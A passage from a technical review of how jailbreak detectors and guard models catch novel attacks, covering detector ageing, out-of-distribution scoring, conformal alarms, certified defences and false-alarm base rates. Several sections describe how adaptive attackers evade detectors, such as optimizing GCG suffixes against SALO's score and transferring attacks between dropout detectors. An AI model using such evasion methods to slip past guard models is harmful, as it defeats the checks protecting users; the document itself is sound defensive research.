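A service that uses a guard model needs to know when attackers start using methods the guard wasn't trained on. The reference distribution here is the set of known attacks rather than ordinary traffic. An attack is out of distribution if it differs from all known attacks, however ordinary or strange its text looks.

### How trained detectors age

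In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The dataset makes a slow decline like this more likely because it covers only general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and about 3,000 of the prompts combine 76 jailbreaks from one website with different harmful requests. Many of the later attacks may therefore have resembled ones from the first month. The researchers also tested a detector retrained every week, which caught 99.7% of the dataset's jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. When they gave it two automated attacks that were not in the dataset, it caught only 14%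 of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

Probes that read a model's hidden states have the same difficulty. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attacks would succeed. On familiar kinds of attack, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for two others. They then held out one of the ten most successful attacks at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out attacks was 74% to 79% for Ministral 8B, but only 41% to 64% for the other four models, where guessing would give about 50%. Predicting success is a different task from recognising an attempt, so these figures don't show how many attacks a detector would miss. But they suggest that different jailbreaks work through different features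 of the prompt, so learning one kind may not help much with another.

Standard tests tend to hide this problem because they draw the training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the standard test and 0.912 on a dataset left out of the probe's training. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and several of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often classify a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset.

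### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses out-of-distribution detection to decide when a guard needs updating. The guard is a small classifier built on GPT-2 that labels prompts safe or unsafe. Like RTV, AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt whose Mahalanobis distance from both a safe and an unsafe group is above a threshold. The groups here are the two classes in the guard's training data. AdaptiveGuard then trains a LoRA adapter on the flagged prompts, one at a time.

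The threshold is the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data. These are the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of new attacks flagged | 95.5% |
| Share of flagged prompts that were attacks | 96.8% |
| F1 score for detection | 96.1% |
| Updates needed to reach the best defence rate on a new attack | 2 (median), 2 to 38 (range) |
| F1 score on the original kind of prompt after updating | 85% (median) |

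The abstract's "96% OOD detection accuracy" appears to be the F1 score. The figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although only 1% of the training prompts lay beyond the threshold. Mahalanobis distance still had a higher F1 score than the three alternatives tested, which included a likelihood ratio and the variance of predictions across an ensemble or repeated dropout passes.

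#### Which attacks counted as unseen?

The researchers tested the guard on ten known types of attack, including role-play personas, ciphers, translation into Zulu and requests embedded in code. They applied each type to 105 harmful requests. The guard wasn't trained to label these attacks unsafe, but its training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from a separate collection, which taught it to give jailbreaks and ordinary prompts different confidence scores. The researchers don't report checking whether that collection contained any of the ten types.

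Length may also have made the attacks easy to spot. The guard's ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, to match the questions that a toll-road company's customers usually ask. Role-play templates are usually much longer, so a length filter might have caught many of them, but the comparison did not include one.

Detection was less reliable in systems of several cooperating AI agents. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 61.8% across four new categories of attack, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The detection rate was lowest, at 52.2%, for attacks carried over from a different task, because their meaning overlapped with the agents' normal reasoning.

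#### Who supplied the labels?

In the AdaptiveGuard experiment, the researchers updated the guard using only attacks it had correctly flagged and left out the false alarms, so nobody had to judge the flagged prompts. In a real service, the flagged prompts would include harmless ones, and the paper describes no step for separating them. If the system labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, one customer's harmless question in Zulu about a toll could train the guard to block other prompts in Zulu.

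The tests would not have revealed such a mistake because, like the tests of RTV, they included no harmless prompts in the style of the attacks. The guard's F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts is only five points higher than it would have scored by flagging everything, because two-thirds of those prompts were unsafe. This assumes that the score treats "unsafe" as the positive label. When the researchers updated all of the guard's parameters instead of an adapter, it caught every attack and scored 80% on ordinary prompts, as a guard that flagged everything would.

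### Other sources of labels

Each week, Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on its own labels for the new prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, as much as retraining with human labels did. But self-labelling relies on attacks changing gradually. If the detector misses an entirely new attack, it labels the attack harmless and is then retrained on that error.

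One might expect the most uncertain prompts to be the most useful for retraining, since they are the likeliest to be new. Piet and colleagues found the opposite:

| Retraining data | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| All new prompts | 99.8% |
| Most uncertain half | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain tenth | 96.8% |
| None (the detector stays as it was) | 98.0% |

Retraining on the uncertain prompts alone was slightly worse than not retraining, probably because the detector's own labels are least reliable for those prompts. Uncertainty might still be a good way to choose prompts for a person to label, but this experiment did not test that.

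A second method in the same study gets its labels from the model's behaviour. If an answer looks harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five different types of harm. This caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, about five times as many as the retrained detector. The method needs no examples of attacks and doesn't depend on how unusual a prompt looks. However, it works only on jailbreaks that can be used with many different requests, and only after the model has written a harmful answer. *From static to adaptive* (2025) also learns from behaviour, updating a memory of attacks according to simulated responses.

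*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guard model. The system measures the average distance between a new conversation and its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and groups conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile into clusters. Once a cluster has 30 members, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

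The company uses this novelty score to find new harmful topics, such as requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues consider new jailbreak techniques too varied to detect reliably automatically, so staff collect examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. Ming and colleagues also criticise AdaptiveGuard's approach because harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

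Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless examples use the same style as the attacks, so that the guard learns not to treat the style as unsafe. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. This process is a practical solution to the labelling problem, but the novelty score only helps people choose what to review.

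### Conformal p-values

Setting a threshold on raw distance is awkward when there are many known attacks, because a distance of 6 might be normal for one attack and extreme for another. A conformal p-value puts all of them on the same scale by asking how many held-back examples of a known attack are at least as unusual as the new prompt:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + number of calibration scores)

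The calibration scores are the distances of known examples that the defender did not use to fit the distance measure. With 99 of them, the calculation works like this:

| Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 4.61 |

If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any distribution, even one that the Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis distance fits poorly. A bad distance measure makes new attacks harder to detect but does not raise the false alarm rate for known ones.

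### Persist-3

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use these p-values to test whether a stream of attacks comes from a known source, meaning a particular attack method used against a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, has five steps:

1. Compute the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance to each known source, using the target model's hidden state reduced to at most 32 dimensions.
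2. Convert each distance into a p-value, and use −ln p as the evidence against that source.
3. Average the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts.
4. Take the smallest of these averages.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The detector takes the minimum because an attack is new only if no known source explains it. Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and prompts from each produce average evidence of 1 against their own source and 4.2 against the other. The first average is below the main experiment's threshold of about 2.56, and the second is above it.

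| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Six from A, then four from B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.28 |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Four from A, then six from B | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| All from a new source unlike either | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| All from a new source similar to B | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

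When the attacker switches from A to B, the window briefly contains a mix of the two that matches neither source, and the score crosses the threshold. This doesn't cause a false alarm because the detector requires three crossings. A new source unlike A or B keeps the score high and triggers the alarm, but a new source that resembles B doesn't trigger it.

#### One prompt or ten

Averaging greatly reduces false alarms. For a prompt from a known source, the evidence against that source exceeds 2.56 about 8% of the time. If ten such prompts are independent, their average exceeds 2.56 in only about one in 6,500 windows. A detector that judges single prompts would need a much higher threshold to match that rate. With 99 calibration scores, no prompt could reach that threshold, because p-values cannot be lower than 0.01.

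#### What it detected

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack sources on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating one source at a time as unknown. Each test stream had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the unknown one. Persist-3 raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of streams. A cumulative version, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, did so in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each raised one in less than 1% of streams that switched between known sources.

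A detection rate of 45.8% is low, given that both detectors had 500 prompts from which to detect the new attack. Each attack's distance from its closest known source explained nearly all the variation in detection rate between attacks, with a correlation of 0.98. Missing an attack that resembles a known one would do little harm if the existing guard could stop it, but similar hidden states don't guarantee that the guard can.

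The cumulative version can pick up weak evidence that a ten-prompt window misses. But old evidence never disappears completely from it, whereas Persist-3's decision depends only on the last 12 prompts. In a test with thresholds set on shorter streams, the cumulative version's false alarm rate rose from 0% for streams of 40 prompts to 14.8% for streams of 1,000, while Persist-3's rose only to 1%.

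#### Escalating attacks that a guard missed

The researchers also added each detector to an existing defence, either MTK or Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for instance to a stricter review. They measured the share of originally successful attacks that the system blocked or escalated:

| Defence | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative version |
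|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer. They also could not have been negative, because escalating more prompts can never reduce the number of attacks caught, so a gain does not show that the alarms pick out the right prompts. Each 100 additional escalations caught between five and eight successful attacks, but about 6% of all prompts in these streams were successful attacks, so escalating prompts at random might have done about as well. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether their alarm is more useful than another with the same number of escalations.

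### A stream of nothing but attacks

Persist-3 assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack. A run of harmless questions would probably also lie far from every known attack, so Persist-3 could flag it as a new source. The experiments included no harmless prompts, so the low false alarm rates apply only to known attacks. To use the method on ordinary traffic, a service would first need another detector to pick out the attacks. If that detector missed a new attack, the attack would never reach Persist-3.

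The guarantees also assume that prompts from one source are independent. An attacker who keeps revising a single prompt until it works sends a series of near-copies, and ten of those may provide little more evidence than one. Persist-3 was also unreliable when the source changed often. It raised a false alarm in 61% of streams that switched between known sources every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of those that switched every 40. When known and unknown attacks alternated every three prompts, it raised an alarm in only 8% of the unknown segments. A service with many users would therefore have to track each user separately, but many users may never send ten attacks.

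Waiting for more evidence also lets the first attacks through. In tests with shorter streams, Persist-3 raised an alarm after about nine prompts from the new source on average, excluding streams where it never raised one. An attacker needs only one harmful answer, so this kind of detector is better suited to showing when the guard needs retraining than to blocking individual prompts.

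## Does detection survive an attacker who knows about it?

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs prompts to evade it.

If the detector's score is fixed and public, an attacker can search for a prompt that gets a harmful answer and also scores below the threshold. The detector's value then depends on whether these two conditions conflict. If nearly every prompt that breaks the model has to score high, the attacker has a serious problem. But if the score measures something the attack doesn't need, such as odd spelling, the attacker can easily remove it.

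### Average and worst cases

AUROC measures how well a detector separates randomly chosen attacks from normal prompts, but an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose a detector catches 95% of working jailbreaks and rarely flags normal prompts, so its AUROC is close to 1. If its misses were independent, an attacker with 60 working jailbreaks would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. Real variants resemble one another, so the chance could be lower. But an attacker who can compute the detector's score can use it to search for a jailbreak that passes.

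Image detectors that work well on average can fail badly in the worst case. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested a classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images. The classifier's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different objects, with an AUROC of 0.924. When an attacker could change each pixel of the CIFAR-100 images by up to 1% of its range, which is hardly visible, the AUROC fell to 0.110. This means an altered CIFAR-100 image looked more familiar to the classifier than a CIFAR-10 image about 89% of the time. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that tiny changes easily fooled the leading detectors of the time.

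### Ten detectors for altered images

Image researchers had much of this debate before jailbreaks existed, over adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees the same thing but a classifier mislabels it. Many researchers thought such images must lie away from natural ones, in regions where the classifier had little training data. If so, a measure of unfamiliarity or uncertainty should detect them.

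*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) combined two such measures. The first was density, or how close an image's representation in the network's last hidden layer was to those of training images with the same label. The second was dropout uncertainty, the variation in predictions across 50 random versions of the network. Together they gave an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the dataset, but only against standard attacks that took no account of the detector.

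Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of these measures. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. An attacker who knew everything about each detector could defeat all ten.

The table shows how much an informed attacker had to alter an image, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixels. A detector that forces larger changes offers some protection, because a person may notice them.

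| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | baseline |
| Networks trained to recognise attacks | 2.26 to 2.31 | at most 34% above baseline |
| Density | 3.81 | no protection |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | about five times baseline |

The networks trained to recognise attacks were the least effective family. It is not surprising that small changes can fool a second network as well as the first. Detectors based on principal components, the main directions in which images vary, also failed. One had seemed to work on digits only because the border pixels of normal digit images are almost always blank, and the attacks had altered them slightly. On CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference between normal and attacked images.

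Density worked well on digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. T3's experiments showed a similar reversal, with plain harmful requests lying closer to the centre of the reference set than safe prompts.

Dropout was the hardest detector to defeat. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it, and 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt at an informed attack. They worked out why that attempt had failed and designed a better attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated dropout. The better attack needed changes to the images five times larger than without a detector, but these were still invisible on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken,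 and thought randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

Hiding the exact detector from attackers helped little. Attacks built against one copy of the dropout detector fooled another copy, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Slightly larger changes to the inputs raised this to 98%.

### Gaps in Bayesian uncertainty

Dropout is only a rough approximation to Bayesian inference, so its failure left open whether a better approximation would work. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, looked for places where dropout goes wrong. They used a generative model to lay out images of digits on a two-dimensional map, then measured a dropout network's uncertainty at each point. The map had holes, regions of meaningless images that the network labelled with great confidence. They attributed these holes to dropout exploring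 only models close to a single solution. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes, but they warned that it is not guaranteed to fill them all.

They also tested several measures of uncertainty on photographs of cats and dogs. Under one attack, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73, but predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, because the network was usually more certain about altered images than about natural ones. An attack that raises the probability of a chosen label also lowers predictive entropy. It can lower mutual information too, because mutual information is part of predictive entropy and can't exceed it. If an ensemble's average prediction gives one of two labels 99%, predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, so mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, can be at most 0.08 bits.

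In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in the code behind the encouraging figure for mutual information, including one that applied softmax twice and another that cropped some of the comparison images incorrectly. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

They then ran their own attacks on four kinds of Bayesian network. One used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that researchers regard as the gold standard. In the most relevant test, half the images were digits like those in the training data and half were clothing. The network rejected the images it was most uncertain about, and the score was its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected all the digits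 first 12.5%.

All four networks scored about 84% on unaltered images. After an attacker altered the clothing images to reduce uncertainty, three scored between 15% and 20%, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47%. Better inference seems to have helped somewhat, but not enough to beat random rejection. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is also impractical beyond a few hundred thousand parameters, and even the small guard models in BAGEL have 86 million each.

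The results show that good uncertainty estimates on ordinary unfamiliar inputs are poor evidence of good estimates on inputs that somebody has optimised. They don't prove that adapter ensembles or dropout would fail on jailbreaks, because these attackers had full access to the networks and could adjust every pixel slightly, which nobody can do with the words of a prompt.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

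Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection and robust classification are closer in difficulty than they seem, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong while a robust classifier has to give the right label. Given a detector that works against all changes up to some size, one can construct a classifier that works against all changes up to half that size.

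Error-correcting codes use the same idea. Suppose we send each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error. If it flips only one bit, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, and the same is true of any code that can detect two errors.

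Now suppose a detector is reliable for changes up to size 8. For any image within 8 of an original photograph of a cat, it either answers "cat" or rejects the image. An attacker alters the photograph by 4. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use the detector's label.
2. If not, search every image within 4 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

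The search must find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer must be "cat".

Tramèr writes "nearly" because the classifier built from the detector handles changes only half as large and is far too slow to use, since searching every nearby image is intractable. Robust detection could therefore be practical even if robust classification is not. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle to robust classifiers is a shortage of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. We should therefore be as surprised by a report of an extremely robust detector as by a report of an extremely robust classifier.

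He used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Twelve implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's reported 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 implied a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best available classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. Results with a mathematical proof fit the theorem much better. A classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% implied that a detector could reach 39% against changes twice as large, and the best proven detector had reached 37%.

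The theorem doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks. It requires a measure of distance in which two steps of size 4 never end more than 8 from the start, and it assumes that the right answer stays the same within that distance. Counting changed words meets the first requirement but not the second, since changing one word can turn a question about baking into one about explosives. A role-play prompt may also have few words in common with the plain request it disguises.

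Its main lesson may apply even more strongly to jailbreaks, though. Rejecting a jailbreak prompt is all the service needs to do, whereas rejecting an altered photograph of a cat still leaves the user without a label. A detector that caught every jailbreak and flagged few harmless prompts would therefore solve jailbreaking, so we should be as sceptical of claims to have built one as of claims to have built a model that nobody can jailbreak.

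### An attack that lost its meaning

Informed attackers have also defeated detectors that use a language model's internal activations, including JBShield, which RTV was built to replace. But one recent test suggests that evading such a detector can have drawbacks for the attacker.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, first studied where a model begins to refuse. They copied hidden states from a harmful prompt into a matching harmless one and checked which ones caused a refusal. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the end of the prompt. They call this pattern the refusal trajectory and trained a small detector, SALO, to recognise it.

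SALO is a detector trained on about 5,500 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, not an uncertainty estimate. The researchers removed the known jailbreaks from those prompts. SALO has an advantage against suffix attacks because each token's hidden states in a language model depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix can change whether the model refuses at the end, but it can't alter the states the model has already computed for the request.

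To test SALO against an adaptive attacker, the researchers ran GCG on 70 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B. One version of the attack optimized only for getting a harmful answer. The other had full access to SALO and also optimized for a lower SALO score.

| Outcome | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| SALO flagged the prompt | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| The model gave a harmful answer | 25.7% | 7.0% |
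| The model gave a harmful answer and SALO missed the prompt | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The adaptive attack got 11 of the 70 prompts past SALO, up from one, but only one of the 11 produced a harmful answer. Another, a request about manipulating financial markets, got a confused reply about a programming tool. Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing the prompt's harmful meaning. If they are right, evading SALO does conflict with getting a harmful answer.

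*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress some of the safety-related attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, while others still carry a signal that the request is harmful. Disabling eight heads raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. The signal can apparently persist even when the model complies, so a detector could use it. However, these attacks were not aimed at the signal, so the result does not show that it would survive an attacker who tried to suppress it.

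#### Was the attack strong enough?

The adaptive attack on SALO was fairly weak. It ran for only 50 steps, and even the ordinary version succeeded on only 25.7% of the requests. The adaptive version also gave much more weight to evading SALO than to getting a harmful answer, and the researchers report no intermediate setting. The drop to 7.0% may therefore reflect this weighting as much as anything about refusal. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on dropout are a reason for caution, because a better-designed attack completely changed the result of their first attempt.

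The sample is also small. One harmful answer escaped detection in 70 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The explanation also has a problem. The suffix came after the request, so it did not change the hidden states at the request's own words. If SALO's score fell, the added tokens must have caused the fall. The attack therefore outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it, and the request remained in the prompt word for word. The confused replies suggest that the suffix distracted the model, but they do not show that evasion *requires* a loss of meaning.

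#### Fluent attacks and other detectors

A fluent attack can change the request itself or place text before it, so the order of processing gives SALO much less protection. SALO still caught at least 98.8% of AutoDAN's readable prompts on three models, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But AutoDAN wasn't designed to evade SALO, and the adaptive test covered only suffixes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SALO depends on the model recognising the harm, so an encoded request that the model doesn't decode may leave no trajectory to detect.

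*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues more broadly that attackers have few options. Successful jailbreaks are hard to find, so they are probably scattered thinly among failed ones, and a slight disturbance should make them fail. The paper's detector searches for such a disturbance and finds one more reliably for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. The argument seems plausible for machine-made suffixes, but Pratap and colleagues describe fluent jailbreaks as surviving both paraphrasing and changes to individual characters.

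The argument that a prompt loses its meaning when it is changed to evade detection is much weaker for most of the uncertainty measures in the earlier sections. SALO's score is supposed to track harm, but perplexity tracks how predictable the wording is. Fluent jailbreaks passed the perplexity filter with their meaning intact even when no one was trying to evade it. Distance from a reference set mostly tracks topic and style, which an attacker can often change without changing the request.

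Entropy may be even easier to evade. If it reflects a conflict between refusing and complying, an attack that makes the model more likely to comply also makes the prompt look more normal. AutoDAN's prompts already made Vicuna's first-token confidence look more normal, although nobody had designed them to evade that detector.

### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Certified methods avoid this problem by proving that no attack of a certain kind can work. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method does this for out-of-distribution images by calculating an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image within a small distance of the original.

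The researchers calculated the limit by tracking the range of values each unit in the network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, where x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and y anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Its value can be as low as 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and as high as 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Passing these ranges through every layer gives a limit on the final confidence, and the researchers trained the network to keep that limit low. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the classifier could never be more than 22.7% confident in any label, no matter how an attacker changed the pixels within the allowed 1%.

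The guaranteed AUROC in the table is calculated as if every foreign image reached the upper limit on its confidence, so no permitted attack can reduce AUROC below this value. The three tests allowed each pixel to change by 3%, 1% and 30% of its range, respectively.

| Normal images | Foreign images | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
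| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

The guarantee is excellent when the two kinds of image are very different and weak when they are similar. It doesn't cover larger changes, or a foreign image that the classifier already classifies with high confidence.

Later work made such guarantees more practical. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined the guarantees with high accuracy. They also used better-adapted attacks to break two earlier defences that had no such guarantees. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certified detection for any network design without extra training.

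### Why text is harder to certify

A small change to every pixel doesn't change what a picture shows, so it makes sense to require the same verdict for all nearby images. Text has no equally good notion of "nearby", because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a harmful request can stay harmful even when it is completely rewritten.

Tokens are also discrete, so there is no narrow range of values to pass through the network as there is for a pixel. The number of possible edits grows very quickly with the number of tokens changed. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 100-token prompt has about 3 million variants that differ in one token and about 5 trillion that differ in two.

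Existing methods can certify text defences without checking every variant of a prompt, but only against limited edits, and they certify refusals or harm filters rather than uncertainty scores. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a harm filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the deletion limit, one of these versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches such attacks, on average, at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without suffixes.

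SmoothLLM makes many copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the adversarial suffix always makes the attack fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that the attack fails with some probability. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model against changes to a limited number of tokens, and reports that the success rate of gradient-based attacks such as GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

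Erase-and-Check relies on the attack having a suffix it can delete, and SmoothLLM relies on there being a small set of characters it can change to stop the attack. Fluent jailbreaks have neither, because the harmful request runs through the whole story. When Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check on such prompts, the attacks' success rate was exactly the same however many tokens the defence could erase.

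## Do the flags mark attacks or merely unusual prompts?

Most prompts sent to a chatbot are harmless, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 95% of the jailbreaks and flags 2% of the other prompts will flag 95 jailbreaks and about 20,000 other prompts, so fewer than 0.5% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

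| Jailbreaks caught | Normal prompts flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 95 | 449,955 | 0.02% |
| 95% | 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.47% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The first row uses the FPR@95 that Ganguly and colleagues report for T3 on JailbreakBench. If that figure means T3 missed 45% of attacks while flagging 5% of safe prompts, about 0.1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. SENTRY's threshold, which flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it, would raise about 250,000 false alarms.

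The general rule is:

odds that a flag is right = (attacks ÷ normal prompts) × (share of attacks flagged ÷ share of normal prompts flagged)

The first ratio here is about 1 to 10,000, so a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the second ratio is above 10,000. The figure of 100 jailbreaks is invented, but even with 1,000 jailbreaks in the million, the detector in the second row would still be right only about 4.5% of the time.

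Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged prompts. An automatic second check can handle 20,000 false alarms because it runs on only 2% of the traffic. If it catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless prompts, about 90 attacks and 200 harmless prompts remain flagged, so 31% of the final flags are correct. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, but a harmless prompt strange enough to trigger the first may well trigger the second. Human review is less practical, since 20,000 prompts at a minute each would take more than 330 hours. Refusing every flagged prompt would block one harmless request in 50, which few services could accept.

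### Thresholds on real traffic

In use, a detector can also flag a larger share of prompts than its threshold was meant to allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts from Dolly to set thresholds at which each detector would flag about 5% of such everyday instructions. At those thresholds, MTK, the detector that ranks reference prompts by distance at each layer, flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts from the ToxicChat collection, depending on the model. Windowed perplexity flagged 12% to 17%.

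With only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with explicit signs of jailbreaking changed little, so obvious attacks among the "harmless" prompts don't explain the excess.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts mostly fixed the false positive rate, but many attacks then got through. These are MTK's averages across 12 kinds of attack:

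| Model | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.935 | 57% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 61% | 16% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.912 | 55% | 37% |

At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors that use a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. In the example of a million prompts, each would raise at most 42 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

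Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. Against SAA, which combines a template with an optimised suffix, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but caught only 1 of 500 prompts at the 5% setting. Most attacks scored higher than most normal prompts, but not high enough to cross the threshold. On Llama 2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of SAA prompts caught from 11% to 100%.

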